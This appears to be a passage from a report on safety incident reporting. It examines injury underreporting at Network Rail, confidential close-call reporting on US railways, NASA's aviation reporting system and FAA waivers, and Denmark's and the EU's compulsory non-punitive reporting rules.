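The reviewers assumed that the true ratio was between 2.7 and 3. On that basis, Network Rail and its contractors had failed to report 500 to 600 over-three-day injuries in five years, or 37% to 42% of the total in these two divisions. About 80% of the missing injuries came from infrastructure projects.

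The estimate depends heavily on the assumed ratio. In the construction industry, employers reported only about two over-three-day injuries for each major one. Lowering the ratio by one removes one missing injury from the estimate for every major injury, and infrastructure projects had 40 to 60 major injuries a year. Using construction's ratio would cut the estimate for these projects from about 480 to between 180 and 280. But construction firms probably underreport too, so the true figure may well be higher.

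The recovery in 2010 is the most convincing evidence. That summer, Network Rail explained the reporting rules again to its staff and contractors. In the next six periods they recorded 801 minor injuries, including 82 over-three-day injuries. In the same periods of 2009 they had recorded 835, including only 32 over-three-day injuries. Since the total hardly changed, many of the missing over-three-day injuries had probably been in the database under a less serious heading. This looks more like reclassification, or failure to check on the injured person, than like injuries going unreported. The guidance may have corrected honest misunderstandings, but managers also knew by then that the regulator and a union were watching, so it is hard to say which mattered more.

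RSSB concluded that most of the underreporting was deliberate, based on 81 interviews and 36 useful contacts through a confidential reporting line. It acknowledged that the people it heard from were not a statistical sample. Some line managers had withheld the information sheet about the reporting line from their staff, which probably reduced the number of contacts.

### Mugs, league tables and contracts

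Network Rail gave teams certificates for days without a reportable accident, and branded fleeces and mugs for a full year. Some staff wore the fleeces with pride. But section managers whose teams had accidents felt publicly shamed, because the company posted each team's count on noticeboards. Callers to the confidential line said some managers denied overtime or gave bad shifts to people who reported injuries.

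Network Rail also ranked its 40 maintenance units in a safety league table, and managers of the bottom ten had to explain themselves to a director. In 2009/10 a unit lost 50 points for an over-three-day injury but could earn up to 60 for investigating an accident well, so reporting the injury did little harm to its score. However, an average unit that missed its 365-day certificate because of one injury lost 4,300 points, about 15% of the lowest score any unit achieved that year. Frontline staff assumed that accidents had the biggest influence on a unit's position, although safety tours by managers accounted for about 40% of the average score.

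Section managers had to travel to London after every reportable accident in their teams, and the journey alone deterred some of them from reporting. Staff also told the reviewers that senior managers' first question after an accident had changed from "How's the guy?" to "How long is he likely to have off?"

The reviewers judged that bonuses were not a significant driver of the underreporting. No formula linked Network Rail's bonuses directly to the accident rate, although the remuneration committee could take safety into account. The committee cut the directors' award for 2009/10 by a further fifth, largely because of workers' deaths. The reviewers' finding is a fair answer to the Unite union, which had attacked the bonuses, but it mainly covers Network Rail's own employees. The reviewers said they could not get a full picture of bonuses at contractors, where most of the unreported injuries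 occurred. A person at one contractor told them that a single reportable accident reduced the company bonus by 10% to 15%.

Contractors were more afraid of losing work. They believed a high accident rate made it harder to win contracts, and often cited Carillion, a construction firm suspended from bidding in 2006. Some thought Network Rail had punished Carillion partly for reporting honestly. A single injury could matter, because at the 2010/11 national target of 0.15 accidents per 100,000 hours, a contractor working a million hours a year would meet the target with one reportable accident and miss it with two.

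Some contractors had an unwritten policy of not reporting such injuries, and others paid injured workers to return on light duties. The reviewers also found that people had moved working hours between projects to make accident rates look lower. Up to 80% of contract staff's work was on contracts without guaranteed hours, so workers who reported an injury might not be hired again.

Nobody at Network Rail appears to have ordered the underreporting, but the company's rewards for clean records affected contractors' income and managers' reputations. Network Rail has since removed the injury penalties and accident-free certificates from its league table. The regulator also commissioned further checks, including *Review of Safety Data, 2012-13* (2013), for which the engineering consultancy Arup visited six contractors.

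### Reporting close calls in confidence

The FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) removes the threat of punishment for reporting. Suppose a conductor leaves a track switch in the wrong position and notices before a train arrives. Nobody is hurt, but reporting the mistake to the railroad could lead to a disciplinary hearing. Under C3RS, the conductor sends the report to a neutral organisation outside the railroad. In the first pilots, the Bureau of Transportation Statistics, a federal agency that could protect the data under a confidentiality law, received the reports. NASA now receives them.

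The conductor is protected from discipline by the railroad and from enforcement by the FRA. The FRA, the railroad and the unions set the limits of this protection in a separate agreement for each site, so NASA refers workers to their own railroad's agreement. The drawback is that a nervous worker has to find out whether the mistake qualifies before deciding to report it.

A peer review team of union, management and FRA members then looks for the root cause (Federal Railroad Administration, 2014). It can recommend a local fix or ask a support team of senior managers for help with a larger one. The railroad monitors the results and tells employees about them. In the model of the decision to report, the protection lowers B, what a worker loses by reporting, and the repairs raise v, the value of reporting to the worker.

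### What the pilots found

The first four pilots were at Union Pacific, Canadian Pacific, New Jersey Transit and Amtrak. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) sponsored an evaluation of what it took to set up the system, how it affected safety and safety culture, and what would keep it going. According to the FRA's final evaluation, derailments fell at three sites, injuries at one and disciplinary hearings at two, while safety culture improved at all four.

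The fall in derailments is the most useful of these results because a derailed train is hard to hide. But improvement at three of the four sites is weak evidence by itself, since at least three would have improved about 31% of the time if derailments at each site had been equally likely to rise or fall. The size of each fall matters more. Train accidents were also becoming rarer nationally, by almost 5% a year between 2000 and 2012, so a site that kept pace with that trend would have had about 13% fewer after three years.

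The other measures are harder to interpret. Recorded injuries did not fall at three sites, but the work may still have become safer, because a confidential system may encourage people to report injuries they would once have hidden. There may have been fewer disciplinary hearings simply because people who reported were promised they would not be disciplined.

The pilot programs ran at sites where management and unions were both willing to sign an agreement, not at randomly chosen sites, and such sites may have been improving anyway. Comparing them with other yards can adjust for the national trend but not for this willingness. An experiment could have drawn lots among willing sites to decide which started the system first.

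### Why large freight railroads stayed out

The FRA turned C3RS from a demonstration into a regular safety initiative in 2014, but participation is voluntary. Two large freight railroads had hosted pilots, but in January 2024 the FRA's head, Amit Bose, was still urging the industry to move beyond promises and join. Norfolk Southern, which had won Harriman awards for many years, had just agreed to take part, according to Fortune (2024).

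The railroads objected to protecting repeat offenders from discipline. Their association said that aviation's equivalent system allows discipline if someone reports the same violation more than once in five years, and it wanted a similar rule for railways. The case for the rule is that without it, a careless worker could ignore the same signal repeatedly and escape punishment by filing a report each time.

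But a second report may point to a hazard rather than a careless worker. If a signal is hard to see from a curve, a conductor who uses that route every day is more likely to miss it twice, and the peer review team would want to know. Under the proposed rule, that conductor would have a reason to hide the second mistake. Somebody would also have to track who had already used the protection, which could make workers doubt that their reports were confidential.

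The most recent evidence comes from a pilot at another large freight operation, which the FRA calls only "a Class I railroad", the category for the biggest companies. The Federal Railroad Administration (2026) published an evaluation of the pilot in July. Researchers at the Volpe Center, a federal transport research centre, examined documents and gathered information from the railroad's safety leaders and peer review team. They aimed to describe how the railroad had put the system into practice and how it could improve it, so the evaluation does not show whether derailments fell. They also heard mainly from the people running the pilot, who may not be the best judges of whether other workers trust it enough to report a mistake.

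## Aviation reporting in the United States since 1975

NASA has run a confidential reporting system for aviation since April 1976, and later copied it for railway workers. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, waives certain penalties for people who report their own mistakes, but the aviation system pays nothing for a clean record.

### TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974, a Boeing 727 bound for Washington National Airport diverted to Dulles because of bad weather. About 44 miles out, a controller cleared it to approach runway 12 without giving a minimum altitude. According to the FAA's *Boeing 727-231*, the captain told the first officer that "eighteen hundred is the bottom", and they started down.

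An altitude of 1,800 feet was safe only for the last part of the approach. Over the hills farther out, the chart gave a minimum of 3,400 feet. The captain noticed that figure on the way down but decided the clearance overrode it. The plane hit Mount Weather in Virginia at about 1,675 feet, killing all 92 people on board.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, concluded that the pilots and the controller had misunderstood each other. The crew believed a controller would clear them for an approach only after they were past all obstacles, while the controller expected them to follow the chart. TWA had written to the FAA about this ambiguity in July 1970 and called it potentially disastrous. The FAA sent its controllers a cautionary notice that December, then cancelled it less than six months later.

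About six weeks before the crash, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* identifies the airline as United. The crew descended to 1,800 feet too early, landed safely, and realised what they had done only when they reviewed the approach. An error like this is easy to hide, because the pilots may be the only people who know. The crew reported theirs under a company programme, begun in January 1974, that promised anonymity and no punishment.

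After contacting the Dulles tower, the airline believed that controllers would issue the clearance closer to the airport in future. It also asked several of its pilots to read the chart, and all read it correctly. It therefore saw no need to recommend anything to the FAA. It warned its own crews that "cleared for approach" generally meant they were on their own, but TWA's pilots did not receive the warning.

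The FAA had no formal system through which pilots or controllers could report unsafe flight procedures near airports. Witnesses told the NTSB that people kept quiet about unsafe conditions because they feared punishment. United had solved that problem for its own staff but had no way to pass the lesson on to the rest of the industry.

### Why the FAA handed its programme to NASA

The FAA started its own reporting programme in April 1975, and most aviation organisations opposed it. In *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, Eisenbraun (1980) traces their mistrust partly to an earlier FAA study of near misses between aircraft. Participants believed the agency had manipulated or left out the information they supplied.

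An earlier FAA scheme, which ran from 1968 to 1971, also promised immunity. The FAA withdrew the promise after about a year, reports fell sharply, and the agency abandoned the scheme because it received too few to be useful. This comes from John Winant, who chaired the advisory committee of the later NASA system and was defending that system's immunity when he gave this account.

The FAA had a conflict of interest because it was asking pilots to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. According to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, published by the pilots' association AOPA, the FAA recognised that its enforcement role would discourage trust in the programme. It therefore asked NASA, which could not punish anyone, to receive and analyse the reports. The two agencies signed an agreement in August 1975, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened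 the following April.

According to John Leyden, president of the air traffic controllers' union, the number of reports then rose about tenfold. The FAA had already offered to waive discipline under its own programme, so immunity alone cannot explain the increase. Pilots also needed to believe the promise, and NASA's involvement made it more credible. The main aviation organisations had also agreed to recommend the new system to their members, which probably helped.

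### The 1979 fight over immunity

Originally, if anyone reported an incident in time, the FAA waived discipline for everyone involved, not just the person who reported it. The FAA also lost the right to punish them if it did not ask NASA within 45 days whether a report existed. The waiver did not cover accidents or crimes, and the FAA could still punish recklessness, gross negligence or wilful misconduct if it learned of them from another source.

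In March 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, announced that he would end "blanket immunity". NASA would still keep reporters' names secret, but the FAA could punish any violation it learned about from other sources. Bond said that in 1976 and 1977 the agency had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots and had been unable to take 116 others, about a quarter of the total, because of the immunity.

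Bond also complained that pilots were filing reports to protect themselves. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. He thought losing the system would not matter much, because the FAA already knew about most of the problems it identified.

His critics replied that the system had received 16,000 reports in less than three years, more than 11,000 of them about human error. A check of about 3,300 FAA enquiries to NASA found matching reports for only 175. John Burton, who chaired the House subcommittee overseeing the FAA, argued that 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA did not ask NASA in time. He blamed faulty FAA equipment or procedures for another 40%.

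Burton's figures weaken Bond's claim about enforcement but not his objection in principle, which was that someone who had endangered a planeload of passengers could escape punishment because a colleague had mailed a form.

The president of the Air Line Pilots Association said nobody would supply detailed information only to have the FAA "build a case against him". But Bond's proposal would have kept the reports confidential. If the head of a union with 30,000 members could misread it, individual pilots might easily have done the same and stopped reporting.

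After a congressional hearing, Bond settled for a narrower waiver that protected only the person who filed the report. The FAA could now complete its investigation and record a violation, and a pilot with an earlier violation lost the protection. In return, the ban on using NASA reports for punishment became part of the federal aviation regulations.

Eisenbraun expected the compromise to change who filed reports. A report now protected only the person who filed it, so each person involved had a reason to file their own. Previous violators, however, had lost a reason to report. He wrote too soon afterwards to measure either effect.

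### What happens to a report

A pilot, mechanic, flight attendant or anyone else can file a report online or by post, and some airlines forward reports that their employees have already made. NASA then handles them as follows:

1. Staff stamp the report with the date it arrived. Two analysts screen it within five working days.
2. If it describes a crime, NASA sends it to the Justice Department and the FAA. If it describes an accident, it goes to the NTSB and the FAA. These are the only reports that leave NASA with the names still attached.
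3. An analyst may telephone the reporter to clear up a detail.
4. NASA returns the identification strip, the part of the form with the reporter's name and address, stamped with the date. This is the reporter's proof of filing, and NASA keeps no copy.
5. Analysts remove anything else that could identify the people involved, code the selected reports and put them in a public database. NASA destroys the originals.

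If a report describes an urgent hazard, NASA acts before it has finished processing the report. It removes the identifying details and alerts whoever can fix the problem, such as the airport or the FAA, but it cannot order a repair.

Once names are removed, nobody can return to the reporter with new questions, so analysts can get more detail only by telephoning beforehand. In 1979 they wanted to call the reporter for about 16% of reports, and they reached about 70% of those people. The reporter also has to keep the strip safe, since NASA has no duplicate.

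### What the FAA waives, and for whom

The current terms are in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), also known as Advisory Circular 00-46F. The FAA may still find that a violation took place, but it will not impose a civil penalty (a fine) or suspend the person's certificate if all four of these conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident, or a case showing that the person lacks the qualifications or competence to fly.
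- No FAA enforcement action has found that the person committed a violation in the five years before the incident.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

Suppose a pilot mishears an instruction on 3 June and descends to 4,000 feet instead of 5,000. A controller notices and tells her that she may have broken a rule. She files a report on 9 June. The FAA opens a case using the controller's records, finds a violation and would normally suspend her certificate for 30 days. She avoids the suspension by showing the stamped strip from her report, but the finding stays on her record.

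| Change to the case | Does the FAA waive the suspension? |
|---|---|
| She files on 20 June | No, because the deadline was 13 June |
| She descended on purpose to get under a cloud | No |
| The plane hits a mast and is badly damaged | No, and NASA passes on her report with her name |
| The FAA found a different violation by her three years earlier | No |
| She filed three reports in the past five years, but the FAA never found a violation | Yes |
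| Nobody else notices the error | There is nothing to waive, and the FAA cannot use her report to start a case |

When the freight railroads' association asked for a similar rule, it misdescribed the FAA's repeat limit, which counts findings of violations, not reports. A pilot can report the same mistake every month and keep protection as long as no enforcement action finds a violation. The limit is stricter in another respect, because an earlier finding that the pilot violated any aviation rule removes protection.

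These rules bring B close to zero in the injured worker's inequality, v + qS ≥ B, because the FAA cannot use the report against the pilot and NASA doesn't give her name to her employer. The FAA can still punish pilots who don't report, so the expected penalty for silence, qS, remains. If a suspension would cost her $8,000 in lost work and she sees a 25% chance of one, a report that takes about half an hour to write is worth $2,000 to her.

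The waiver is therefore most valuable to a pilot who thinks someone saw the mistake, and Bond's complaint about defensive reports was a fair description of how it works. But a defensive report can still contain useful information about a confusing chart. For an unseen error such as the United crew's, q is close to zero, so the waiver is worth very little. Reports of such errors depend on secrecy and on pilots wanting to warn others.

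Most air traffic controllers have a separate reporting programme with its own terms, so the waiver in the circular does not apply to them.

### From 400 reports a month to 10,000

The system's designers expected about 2,000 reports a year. By 1979 the system was receiving more than 5,000 a year, and the number has since grown greatly.

| Period | Reports |
|---|---|
| First years | About 400 a month |
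| 2014 | 90,100 |
| 2019 | 107,879 |
| 2020 | 65,656 |
| 2021 | 85,541 |
| 2022 | 95,509 |
| 2023 | 106,087 |
| 2025 (NASA's upper estimate) | 126,000 |

According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), the total number of reports has passed 2.3 million, and more than 10,000 now generally arrive each month. Fewer arrived in February 2026 (8,846).

The number of reports NASA receives cannot show whether flying has become more or less safe. Reports fell 39% in 2020 because far fewer planes flew during the pandemic (NASA, 2021). Airlines also forward many reports automatically from their own programmes. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 submission to the White House budget office, lists 107,100 of the 126,000 expected reports (85%) as coming this way. An airline that joins or leaves this arrangement can therefore change the count without any change in what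 its pilots do.

The mix of reporters has also shifted. Controllers filed 44.5% of reports in the late 1970s and 3% in February 2026. The number of reports from controllers rose over that time, from about 185 a month (assuming 5,000 reports a year in total) to 266, but reports from airline pilots rose faster and overtook them. A researcher who compared the percentage of reports about control-tower problems in the two periods would therefore mostly be measuring the change in who files reports.

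Because reporting is voluntary and nobody knows how many incidents go unreported, the database can't be used to calculate how often any kind of error occurs. It is more useful for finding out how an error happens. Fifty reports of a misread taxiway sign may be enough to show what is wrong with the sign, even if 500 other pilots misread it and didn't report it.

### Employee reports at airlines and charter firms

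Many of the forwarded reports come from an Aviation Safety Action Program, or ASAP. Employees report to their own company, and a committee with members from the company, the FAA and usually a union decides what to do about each case. It normally responds with a correction such as extra training. These programmes give the company details that NASA would have removed, so it can act on a problem with a particular crew or route.

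The Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF) runs a joint programme for smaller operators, and its recent figures show how hard it is to interpret a fall in reports. Monthly reports fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June, while regulatory violations fell from six to zero. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) offers several possible explanations, including the end of winter weather, better compliance and lower participation. The *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* calls the decline encouraging but says the foundation will watch for "reporting fatigue".

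NASA also called the 2023 increase in reports to its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) a "positive indication of a healthy safety culture", according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. A rise or a fall could each be good news, but if both are interpreted that way, the counts cannot be used to test whether safety is improving.

Incidents that are hard to hide, such as emergencies declared over the radio, are a better test, just as deaths are for safety at work. ACSF (2026) found that declared emergencies fell from 57 in one quarter to fewer than 30 in each of the last four quarters. This suggests that safety really did improve, unless the member companies were also flying less.

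ACSF is also reassured by the stable mix of reports, since altitude errors and planes passing too close together have made up 31% to 33% of the total every year since 2024. This is weaker evidence, because controllers can often see both kinds of incident on radar, so they are among the last that pilots would hide. However, if pilots had started to hide minor errors, the share of these visible incidents should have risen, and it didn't.

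### Southwest Airlines and leniency for companies

NASA's system and the employee programmes protect individuals. Since 1990 the FAA has also run a voluntary disclosure programme for companies, which is the closer model for an AI developer that reports on itself. An airline can avoid a fine for a violation if it tells the FAA before the agency finds out. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the airline must stop it immediately and produce a plan to prevent a repeat.

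In March 2007 Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had missed mandatory inspections for cracks in the fuselages of some of its older Boeing 737s. The FAA later counted 59,791 flights that 46 planes had made while overdue for inspection. After the disclosure, Southwest should have grounded those planes until they were inspected, but they made another 1,451 flights over the next nine days. Inspectors then found fatigue cracks in several of them.

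The FAA supervisor responsible for Southwest's maintenance knew that the planes were still flying. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that he had allowed this and had encouraged the airline to use the disclosure programme, which would spare it a penalty. The airline's manager for dealing with the FAA had been an inspector under the same supervisor. The inspector general called the relationship "overly collaborative".

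Two FAA inspectors, Charalambe Boutris and Douglas Peters, made the case public. They testified in April 2008 before the House transportation committee. James Oberstar chaired the committee and had led its hearing on railway injuries six months earlier. By then the FAA had proposed fining Southwest $10.2 million, and the airline settled for $7.5 million in 2009.

The disclosure was useful because it put the missed inspections on record. The abuse came afterwards, when an official granted the airline leniency without enforcing the condition that the violation had stopped. A pilot's misheard instruction is over within minutes, but a company's violation can continue while the company benefits from having reported it. Whoever accepts such a disclosure has to check that the violation has been corrected, and an official who depends on good relations with the company may be reluctant to do so.

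The inspector general recommended that a second FAA manager review each disclosure before the agency accepted it. A second review makes it harder for one manager to favor an airline, but the process still relies on the airline to describe its own violation accurately.

### What the reports have changed

The best evidence for the NASA system is the hazards that were fixed after pilots reported them. In the late 1970s a pilot near Las Vegas, following a controller's directions at 3,500 feet, asked at least three times for the minimum safe altitude before he was told it was 4,800 feet. His was the second such report, and NASA alerted the FAA, which changed the local procedures. A very similar misunderstanding had killed everyone on Flight 514, after an earlier warning had not gone beyond one airline.

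NASA has issued more than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. Many concern mundane problems such as faded taxiway markings. NASA says the reports also contributed to the 1981 rule against unnecessary cockpit conversation during critical phases of flight and to the early development of collision-warning equipment.

It is much harder to show that the system prevented accidents, and NASA itself calls the number prevented "unknowable". Comparable countries are poor control groups because several copied the scheme and others, such as Denmark, made reporting compulsory while protecting the reporter.

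The crash of Flight 514 also led to several reforms at once. The FAA ordered airlines to install equipment that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground, changed its rules for approach clearances and gave controllers an alarm for planes at the wrong altitude. The FAA considers the warning equipment the most important of these. With later improvements, the equipment helped cut the rate of this kind of crash from one in every three million flights to less than one in every 20 million. Incident reports may account for some of the reduction, but nobody can tell how much.

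NASA's contract for processing the reports costs about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 a report, so preventing one airliner crash in several decades would easily justify keeping the system.

### The collision near Reagan National Airport

On 29 January 2025, an American Eagle regional jet approaching Washington's Reagan National Airport (where Flight 514 had been headed) collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac. All 67 people on the two aircraft died.

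Warnings had been accumulating for years. Between October 2021 and December 2024, helicopters and commercial planes near Reagan National Airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times, or about 13 times a day, according to the NTSB's urgent recommendations of March 2025. In 85 of those cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

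Those counts came from recorded flight data rather than pilots' reports, so they avoid self-selection. The NTSB could also compare them with the 944,179 commercial take-offs and landings, which gives one encounter for every 62 of them. Most of these encounters were probably legal and many were harmless, because helicopters were allowed to pass close to the airport if their pilots could see the planes and keep clear.

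Voluntary reports described the same danger. The NTSB reviewed reports and other records of encounters with helicopters from 2011 to 2024 and found that most happened while planes were coming in to land. At least once a month, an airline crew received an instruction from collision-warning equipment to climb or descend to avoid a helicopter. In more than half of those cases, the helicopter may have been above its permitted altitude.

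The helicopter route left very little room for error. A helicopter at the 200-foot limit along the river's eastern bank could pass about 75 feet below a plane approaching runway 33, which the jet was using.

In January 2026 the NTSB found that the probable cause included the FAA's decision to place the helicopter route so close to the approach. It also cited the FAA's failure to regularly review its helicopter routes and the available data, or to act on recommendations to reduce the risk of a collision. The causes also included the air traffic system's heavy reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other.

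In 1974, United's warning reached few people beyond its own pilots and one control tower. By 2025 the FAA had reports, flight data and cockpit alarms, but it had not moved the helicopters in response. Protection from punishment can persuade pilots to report a hazard, but it gives the agency that receives the reports no further reason to act on them, especially when a change would inconvenience other users of the airspace. The FAA closed the dangerous stretch of the route to most helicopters in March 2025, within days of the NTSB's recommendations.

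## Denmark and the European Union: compulsory reports without punishment

Reporting mistakes to NASA is voluntary for American pilots, but since August 2001 Danish pilots, air traffic controllers and aircraft mechanics have had to report theirs. In return, the state does not prosecute them over what they report. The European Union later adopted a similar arrangement for all its member states.

### Why Denmark changed its law

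A loss of separation occurs when two aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. Danish air traffic controllers had to report these events even before 2001, but those who were partly or wholly at fault risked punishment if they did. Pilots also filed reports, with no protection from prosecution or from journalists who asked to see the reports, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization.

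In 2000 the chairman of the Danish controllers' association described the problem on prime-time television, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide from GAIN, an international network of airlines, unions and regulators. A parliamentary committee asked the industry to explain, and parliament passed a new law the following year. It made reporting compulsory, with a fine for failing to report. People who reported could not be prosecuted or disciplined on the basis of their reports. The reports were also exempt from the freedom of information act, and breaking their confidentiality was an offence. In return, the regulator had to give the public anonymous statistics twice a year.

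SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) describes it as the only Danish law that guarantees immunity for an otherwise punishable offence. The article draws on an account by Peter Nørbjerg, who headed incident investigation at Naviair, the company that employs Denmark's controllers. The immunity does not cover:

- an event that ends in an accident;
- deliberate sabotage;
- gross negligence;
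- negligence due to alcohol or drugs;
- an event reported more than 72 hours after it happened.

At Naviair, reports go into a locked compartment that only the safety investigators can open. The investigators give a reporter's name to management only in cases of gross negligence, substance abuse or doubtful competence. The employer may then retrain the controller or withdraw their certification, provided the purpose is safety and not punishment. A controller may still lose their job this way, so B, what the reporter stands to lose, is small but not zero.

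The law also affects the other side of the reporting inequality. The fine gives S, the penalty for silence, a definite value. The duty to report raises q, the chance of being found out, because a pilot and a controller often have to report the same event. If the pilot reports the controller's mistake, the controller keeps the immunity only by reporting it too. When both must report, a controller who stays silent is relying on the pilot to break the law as well.

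### From 15 reports to 980

Naviair received 20 reports from controllers in the first 24 hours and 980 in the first year, compared with 15 in the year before. EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic management, published these figures in the company's own account in *ATM Incident Reporting Culture* (2005). Naviair warned against comparing the two yearly totals directly, because the law also made controllers report many things they had never had to report before, such as equipment failures and departures from procedure. People still often quote the rise as if controllers had become 65 times more willing to report.

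Losses of separation are a fairer comparison, since controllers had to report them under both systems. According to GAIN, these reports rose from 15 to between 40 and 50. Chance is unlikely to explain the rise, because a split as uneven as 15 and 40 would occur less than one time in a thousand if nothing had changed.

National figures also rose. Denmark received 3,617 reports in 2002, about 69% of them on flight operations, 24% on air traffic control, 6% on technical faults and 1% on airports. Reports about flight operations increased by more than 75% compared with the old flight occurrence reports. The air traffic control share is about 870 reports, reasonably close to Naviair's 980 for a different twelve months.

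In the identity R = N × p, the law widened the definition of N, which accounts for most of the jump to 980, and raised p, the reporting rate. Neither change made flying more dangerous. Controllers filed more reports on the first day than in the whole previous year, and the danger in Danish airspace is very unlikely to have risen that much overnight.

If the real number of losses of separation was the same in both years, and controllers reported every one under the new law, they had reported between 30% and 38% of them before it. If they still did not report some under the new law, the old rate was even lower.

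If the Danish government had offered Naviair a bonus for any year with no more than 20 reported losses of separation, the company would have earned it in the last year of the old law, when controllers were probably hiding most such losses, and missed it in the first year of the new one. To encourage reporting, Naviair wrote to every controller, and its investigators held briefings where they answered questions such as "Can we trust this new system?" A manager whose pay depended on a low count would have had good reason to skip the briefings. If the controllers had shared the bonus, it would also have raised B just after parliament had cut B to nearly zero.

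Paying controllers for a high number of reports would cause a different problem, because they could collect the money by reporting trivial events. GAIN warned against monthly reporting quotas.

Comparisons can discourage reporting even when no money is attached. EUROCONTROL found that some countries and air traffic companies were reluctant to share incident data because they feared looking worse than others. Its task force also worried that badly chosen safety indicators could undo the effort to make people feel safe reporting. Naviair, writing about itself, said that management should expect unpleasant news when it introduces a reporting system, and that the safest companies may at first look like the most dangerous.

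Denmark said that the reports had revealed many situations in which an aircraft or vehicle might have strayed onto a runway in use, and that the authority and air traffic companies had acted on them. However, the paper gives no accident figures, and the authority was assessing its own programme. The paper is good evidence that the law produced reports, but not that it prevented collisions.

### The European regulation

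From 2003, the EU required its members to collect reports of certain incidents. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 216/2008* (2008) barred them from starting proceedings over unpremeditated or unintentional breaches, without affecting criminal law. The current rules are in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), which has applied since November 2015.

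Every aviation organisation, every member state and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) must run two reporting channels. The mandatory channel covers listed events that may pose a significant risk, such as near collisions, structural defects and fuel problems. Pilots in command, controllers, mechanics and certain airport and ground staff must use it. The voluntary channel takes reports of other hazards, and reports from people who are not required to report.

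People with a duty to report have 72 hours to do so after learning of an event, and their organisation then has another 72 hours to tell the regulator, so the regulator should know within six days. The Danish limit ran from the event itself, which was harsher on a mechanic who discovered a mistake a week later.

The databases do not record names and addresses. This gives less protection in a small company, where a description of the event may identify the only mechanic on duty. The European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2021) found that this problem persisted, although every member state and most organisations had procedures for anonymising reports.

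The regulation protects reporters from their employers as well as from the state. Each organisation must adopt internal rules on "just culture", and each member state must appoint a body to see that the protection works. Under a just culture, people do not face punishment for actions in keeping with their experience and training, but "gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts are not tolerated". An employer can still act against wilful misconduct, or against someone who showed a serious disregard for an obvious risk and profoundly failed in their professional duty.

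The protection also covers other people mentioned in a report. As in Denmark, they lose it if they had a duty to report the same event and deliberately did not.

The European protection is weaker than the Danish one in that national criminal law takes precedence over it. Mechanics who file identical reports in different countries may therefore face different risks of prosecution. Injured third parties can still sue for damages, though member states can choose to keep the reports out of civil and criminal cases.

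The preamble to the EU regulation also rules out governments using the reports they exchange "to establish benchmarks for safety performance". According to the European Commission, some countries had previously held back data because they feared such comparisons, including their use in marketing. A contract that paid an airline for having few reported events would create the same fear and add a financial reason to withhold reports.

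### Does immunity shield wrongdoing?

A prosecutor might reasonably ask why someone who endangered 150 passengers should avoid trial by filing a report, and victims might ask why the law keeps that report secret from them.

Advocates of just culture accept part of this objection. GAIN argued that a blanket amnesty would lack credibility with employees and could offend natural justice. In a foreword to its guide, the psychologist James Reason criticised the earlier "no-blame culture" for failing to confront people who wilfully, and often repeatedly, took dangerous risks. He wrote that aviation organisations that had tried to separate culpable actions from blameless ones generally judged only about 10% of the actions contributing to bad events to be culpable. If so, most people with something to report do not need an amnesty for serious wrongdoing.

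The best reply is that prosecutors gave up cases they would mostly never have heard about. *Article 16 Protection of the information source*, in the version Britain kept after leaving the EU, requires the regulator to refrain from proceedings over inadvertent breaches that it knows of only because somebody reported them. The bar does not apply if a radar recording reveals the same mistake. The old Danish system threatened more people with punishment, but it produced 15 reports a year, and controllers who successfully hid their mistakes went unpunished too.

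This reply is weaker when a report leads investigators to other evidence of an offence, since the public may then feel that the authorities know too much to do nothing. It also leaves open who decides whether negligence was "gross". A reporter has 72 hours to decide whether to confess, while a court may take years to judge the same conduct and will know how it ended. New Zealand's regulator tried to act only against recklessness, but its aviation law still made carelessness an offence. According to GAIN, the regulator believed this made many people hesitate to report.

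The exception for wilful violations may deter reporting even more. *Procedural justice for all?* (Woodlock, 2022) cites earlier research suggesting that 30% to 40% of aircraft maintenance staff regularly depart from official procedures. A mechanic might skip a check, as everyone else in the hangar does, because the right tool is missing. A report of this would be very useful, but the mechanic would be admitting to a deliberate breach. EUROCONTROL's guidance sensibly suggests questioning the rule and the workplace when staff cannot do the job by following the rules strictly, but the mechanic still has to trust the employer to do so.

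### Fear of prosecution, and the latest evaluation

In 2005 EUROCONTROL found that the legal obstacles to reporting had hardly changed since 2002. The two main ones were fear of prosecution and fear that names and details would become public. That year, Helios Airways Flight 522 crashed in Greece, killing 121 people. A Greek court later convicted four people, including the airline's chief pilot and a maintenance engineer, of manslaughter by negligence. The engineer won on appeal after eight years of litigation. Protection for people who report incidents would probably not have spared him, because the case arose from a fatal crash. But other engineers could still conclude that an honest mistake might put them in court.

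Woodlock surveyed licensed maintenance engineers in Norway, Sweden and Portugal about their experience of the European rules. Their support for the rules and the authorities was more strongly associated with finding the process fair than with anxiety about legal consequences. Legal anxiety had the most influence in Portugal, while engineers in Sweden found the process fairest. The same regulation applied in all three countries, so the difference suggests that local courts, employers or habits matter too. A survey cannot measure how many reports fear prevented. According to official reports, reporting generally increased in all three countries after 2015.

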